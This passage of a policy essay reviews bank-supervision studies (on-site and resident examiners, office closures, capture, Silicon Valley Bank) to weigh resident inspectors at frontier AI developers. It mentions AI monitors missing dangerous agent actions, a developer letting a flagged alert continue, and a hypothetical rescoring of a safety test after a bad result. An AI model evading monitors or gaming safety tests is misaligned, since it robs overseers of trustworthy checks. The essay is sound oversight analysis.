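The economists found this, but the effects were small. On average, ratings differed from the prediction by 0.027 grades more in on-site examinations than in off-site ones. Since the differences come in whole grades, this amounts to about one extra one-grade difference in every 37 examinations. Ratings were also 0.033 grades closer to the prediction when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles away. On-site examination mattered mainly at companies whose shares were not publicly traded, and had almost no effect at listed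 companies, about which the market already knows a lot.

Even a listed frontier developer resembles a private bank in its safety practices, because investors don't see its agent logs. On-site access might therefore add more at a frontier developer than at a typical listed bank.

A rating that differs from the prediction isn't necessarily more accurate, because an examiner can visit a bank and get the wrong impression. After unexpectedly lenient ratings, the share of bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. If examiners had been lenient because they had seen something reassuring, those banks should have done no worse than others. Some of the leniency was probably a mistake, or it encouraged banks to take more risk.

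Ratings influence banks. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, banks' assets fell by 5.9% and their capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that the effect remains after accounting for some examiners being generally tougher than others, which suggests examiners respond to something specific about the bank. However, the study can't show how often examiners are right. It also provides little evidence about resident examiners at the biggest banks, because it excludes companies with $100 billion or more in assets from 2019 onward, after the Federal Reserve stopped giving them numerical ratings.

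### What happened when examiners moved away

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) tested whether nearby examiners change a bank's conduct. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* covers about 30 years of field office closures at the OCC, a US bank regulator. When an office closed, a more distant one took over its banks. The researchers compared these banks with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time, so that a local recession would affect both groups.

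After a closure, the affected banks' ratio of core capital to total assets fell by 3.7% relative to the other banks. Core capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 3.7% is a proportional fall, so a ratio of 9% would have dropped to about 8.7%. The banks reduced their capital deliberately, increasing dividends by 10% more than the comparison banks did, according to the economists' own summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Gopalan and colleagues report in the published version of the paper that the banks also lent more.

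The fall in capital appeared about a year after the closure and lasted more than four years. The quarterly failure rate rose after two to three years, by an estimated 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points depending on the comparison. Over four years, an increase of that size would mean roughly one additional failure for every 125 to 210 affected banks. The estimate is fairly uncertain, and in the strictest comparison it is barely statistically significant.

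Several checks make other explanations less likely. Banks increased their capital when an office opened nearby, and closures had no effect on neighbouring state-chartered banks, which the OCC doesn't supervise. The OCC usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business, so the condition of the small office's banks doesn't seem to have prompted the closures. The evidence on driving time is weaker. Longer drives were associated with larger falls in capital in some comparisons, but in the strictest one, Gopalan and colleagues split the banks into two groups by size and found this in only one group.

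The OCC's headquarters in Washington could see every bank's capital ratio in its regular reports. But local examiners often require a bank to hold much more capital than the legal minimum, and setting that requirement takes knowledge of the particular bank. Someone in Washington could see a ratio of 8.7% without knowing that the bank needed 10%. Likewise, an AI regulator could receive an accurate miss rate for a monitor without knowing that even a low rate was dangerous in one research environment.

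*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage) found similar effects at small community banks under three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. After a regulator closed a local office, banks lent 6–10% more, and a larger share went to riskier kinds of loan. They also set aside less money for bad loans, and did so later. Banks whose local regulatory office had closed before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. But examiners travel to community banks instead of working inside them, so the study tests whether having examiners nearby helps, not whether residents do better than frequent visitors.

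In 1983, the regional authority that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff quit instead of moving. Only 11 employees stayed, two of them field agents, according to a presentation by Kandrac and Schlusche. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that, with few examiners left, the institutions grew faster, made riskier loans and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more because the authorities took longer to close insolvent institutions.

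In 1986, 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions arrived for six weeks of intensive work. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report that the additional risk-taking stopped after the extra staff arrived. These staff were visitors too, so the episode is better evidence for having enough examiners than for stationing them inside the firms.

The largest banks get the most continuous supervision, but they also tend to be the most complicated, which makes comparisons difficult. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) therefore compares banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. A bank among the five largest in its district probably gets more attention than an equally large bank in a district with bigger ones. The banks in the top five took less risk. This supports closer supervision of large firms,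 but the study doesn't separate the effect of resident inspectors from that of other kinds of supervision.

### Resident examiners and capture

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firm it oversees. An examiner who spends every day at one bank may begin to see the bank's problems as its managers do. American Banker reported that the OCC started placing resident examiners in large banks in the 1990s to watch management closely, but that many people came to see the programme as a cause of capture.

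In 2013, current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore and a former International Monetary Fund employee reviewed the work of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). They worked on site from 28 October to 5 November (OCC, 2013). They recommended moving resident examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices, and rotating examiners regularly.

The OCC kept some resident examiners but planned to reduce their number, American Banker reported. In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC promised to move large-bank examiners to another bank every five years in cities with several large banks. In a follow-up review published by the OCC (2016), the reviewers judged its supervision of large and midsize banks more effective than three years earlier, but they didn't measure whether banks behaved better.

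The studies of office closures test for capture. If nearby examiners were mostly serving the banks' interests, banks should have become no riskier when those examiners moved away. The banks became riskier, so the benefits of proximity outweighed any capture. Even substantial capture might not cancel those benefits. If presence doubles the share of problems that examiners find, familiarity would have to halve the share they act on to cancel the gain. But most of this evidence concerns visiting examiners, who have less opportunity than residents to grow close to a bank's staff.

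Other findings suggest that closeness can make examiners more lenient. Lim and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which the economist Sumit Agarwal and his co-authors compared state and federal regulators who took turns examining the same banks. The state regulators were more lenient, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks with a longer relationship with the regulator's local office reacted less when it closed. Examiners who had known a bank for years may already have become less strict, so closing the office removed less oversight.

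Hsu writes that before the financial crisis many supervisory teams, each responsible for one bank, believed their own bank was above average. Regulators responded with committees and standard procedures, which made the teams more consistent but slower. Even without capture, a firm's treatment depends partly on which examiner it gets. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that an examiner who rated other banks a full grade more harshly than another examiner did, relative to predicted ratings, would rate the next bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Rotating examiners limits how long a bank can benefit from a lenient one, but each replacement has to learn how the bank works from the beginning.

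Rotating inspectors doesn't help if the pressure comes from politicians. In January 2006, American bank regulators proposed guidance to limit risky lending on commercial property. Tarullo recounts that members of Congress from both parties complained that this would harm economic growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many after heavy losses on such loans. He argues that strict supervision has few supporters in good times, because most people want credit and hardly anyone worries about a crisis that may be years away. Frontier AI has some of the same politics, since customers and investors want the next model soon.

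### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size within a few years by taking deposits from start-ups and technology companies, and it put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, while many start-ups needed their deposits back. At the end of the year, the bank reported equity of $15 billion, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. Accounting rules let it leave most of the loss on its bonds out of its reported capital, which was well above the legal minimum.

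On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published its own review and many of its supervisory documents. Its inspector general investigated separately. Tarullo uses all of this in his account. The table lists the main warning signs and what supervisors did about them.

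| Warning sign | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|
| Insurance didn't cover 94% of deposits, compared with about 45% across the industry, and the depositors were concentrated in one sector | No evidence that they recognised how a downturn in that sector could drain the bank |
| Long-term bonds lost value as interest rates rose | Some concerns about how the bank managed this risk, but no sign that they grasped its severity; the bonds' high credit quality seems to have reassured them |
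| The bank's cash reserves fell short in its own stress test in July 2022 | May have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was "operational"; took no action |
| After bad results from its risk models, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices | No quick or tough action |
| The bank managed the risk of running out of cash poorly | Identified the problem, but were slow to send formal warnings or lower the bank's rating |

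More access would have helped little with the deposits and bonds, because supervisors already had the figures. They concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing cash and did not look closely enough at how much cash it could raise. An inspector at an AI developer could make the same mistake by checking that the company has a procedure for reviewing alerts without asking what the agents that triggered the alerts were doing.

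The failed stress test and the altered models are clearer examples of supervisors who had the facts and didn't act on them. Tarullo writes that the official reviews don't establish how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from senior officials who were slow to approve tougher measures. The reviews contain little about the discussions among supervisors, so an examiner may have raised the right concern and been overruled.

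Tarullo thinks the way agencies manage their examiners can make this worse. Agency leaders find it hard to judge examiners' work, so they try to direct it with standard procedures, which may discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision valuable. He also warns against concluding too much from one failure. Decisions that look foolish now may have seemed reasonable at the time, and the public rarely hears about banks that supervisors rescued from trouble early.

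OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026 shows that people inside a developer can also see a problem and let it continue. A resident inspector might have agreed with the on-call staff. To be useful, a resident inspector would need someone to take a disagreement to and a deadline for an answer. For example, if a developer changed the scoring of a safety test after a bad result, the case could go automatically to a senior official who had never worked at that company. The regulator should also record any objection it overrules, so that later reviewers can tell whether its inspectors or its managers missed the problem.

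### What carries over to AI developers

Beyhaghi and colleagues could study more than 2,500 companies, but only about ten developers have the most advanced models. Even if a regulator placed resident inspectors at five of the ten and compared the results, chance could easily produce or hide a difference. Rotating inspectors is also harder with so few firms. A bank examiner who moves to another lender takes some knowledge of how the first one works, but an inspector who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic might know how to train a competing model.

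Bank regulators use "horizontal" examinations to check the same practice at several banks, which helps them spot outliers and problems that many banks share, according to Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a conference on bank regulation. Because there are few leading AI developers, a regulator could ask all of them the same question within a month. Resident inspectors who each know one company well would be good at interpreting the answers, and comparing them would make it harder for the inspectors to believe that their own company was above average.

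Frontier models change much faster than most bank portfolios, so a twelve-week examination could be out of date before it ended. This makes continuous presence more attractive than in banking. Continuous presence would also leave no unwatched days like those that polluters exploited when air monitors were off. Hsu, who faces a milder form of the problem at banks, proposes automated monitoring for routine matters, continuous monitoring of the bank's own risk reports for more important ones, and full examinations only for the highest risks. An AI regulator could divide its work similarly if it had a dependable stream of data to monitor.

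Bank examiners can also measure a bank against legal minimums for capital and cash. A bank can meet such rules and still be in danger, as Silicon Valley Bank was, but examiners can cite the rules in a dispute. No law sets a comparable limit on how many dangerous actions an AI monitor may miss. A resident inspector who found a miss rate of 8% unacceptable would have only a personal opinion to set against the developer's, and the inspector's superiors would find it hard to tell good judgement from excessive strictness or capture. Developers' safety cases could fill part of this gap if they committed the company to specific figures.

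Expertise may be the tightest limit. Two residents at each of ten developers would take 20 people, half of the AI Office's safety staff in June 2026, and someone would still have to read the documents and test the models. Developers would probably offer the best inspectors better-paid jobs. The hope of such an offer could make a resident more lenient or encourage them to do impressive work. A waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners would reduce the risk of leniency but make recruitment harder. The Little Rock episode shows what can happen when experienced staff leave faster than a regulator can replace them.

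The bank studies give the most support to a nearby office whose examiners visit often and know each firm well, a less ambitious arrangement than residence. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that office would be in San Francisco. Officials there could get to know the engineers, attend demonstrations and follow up a worrying figure within a day. California and the EU are the obvious authorities to run it, but neither could currently do so with full powers. California's law on frontier developers doesn't provide for inspections, and the EU's power of entry applies only within its borders.
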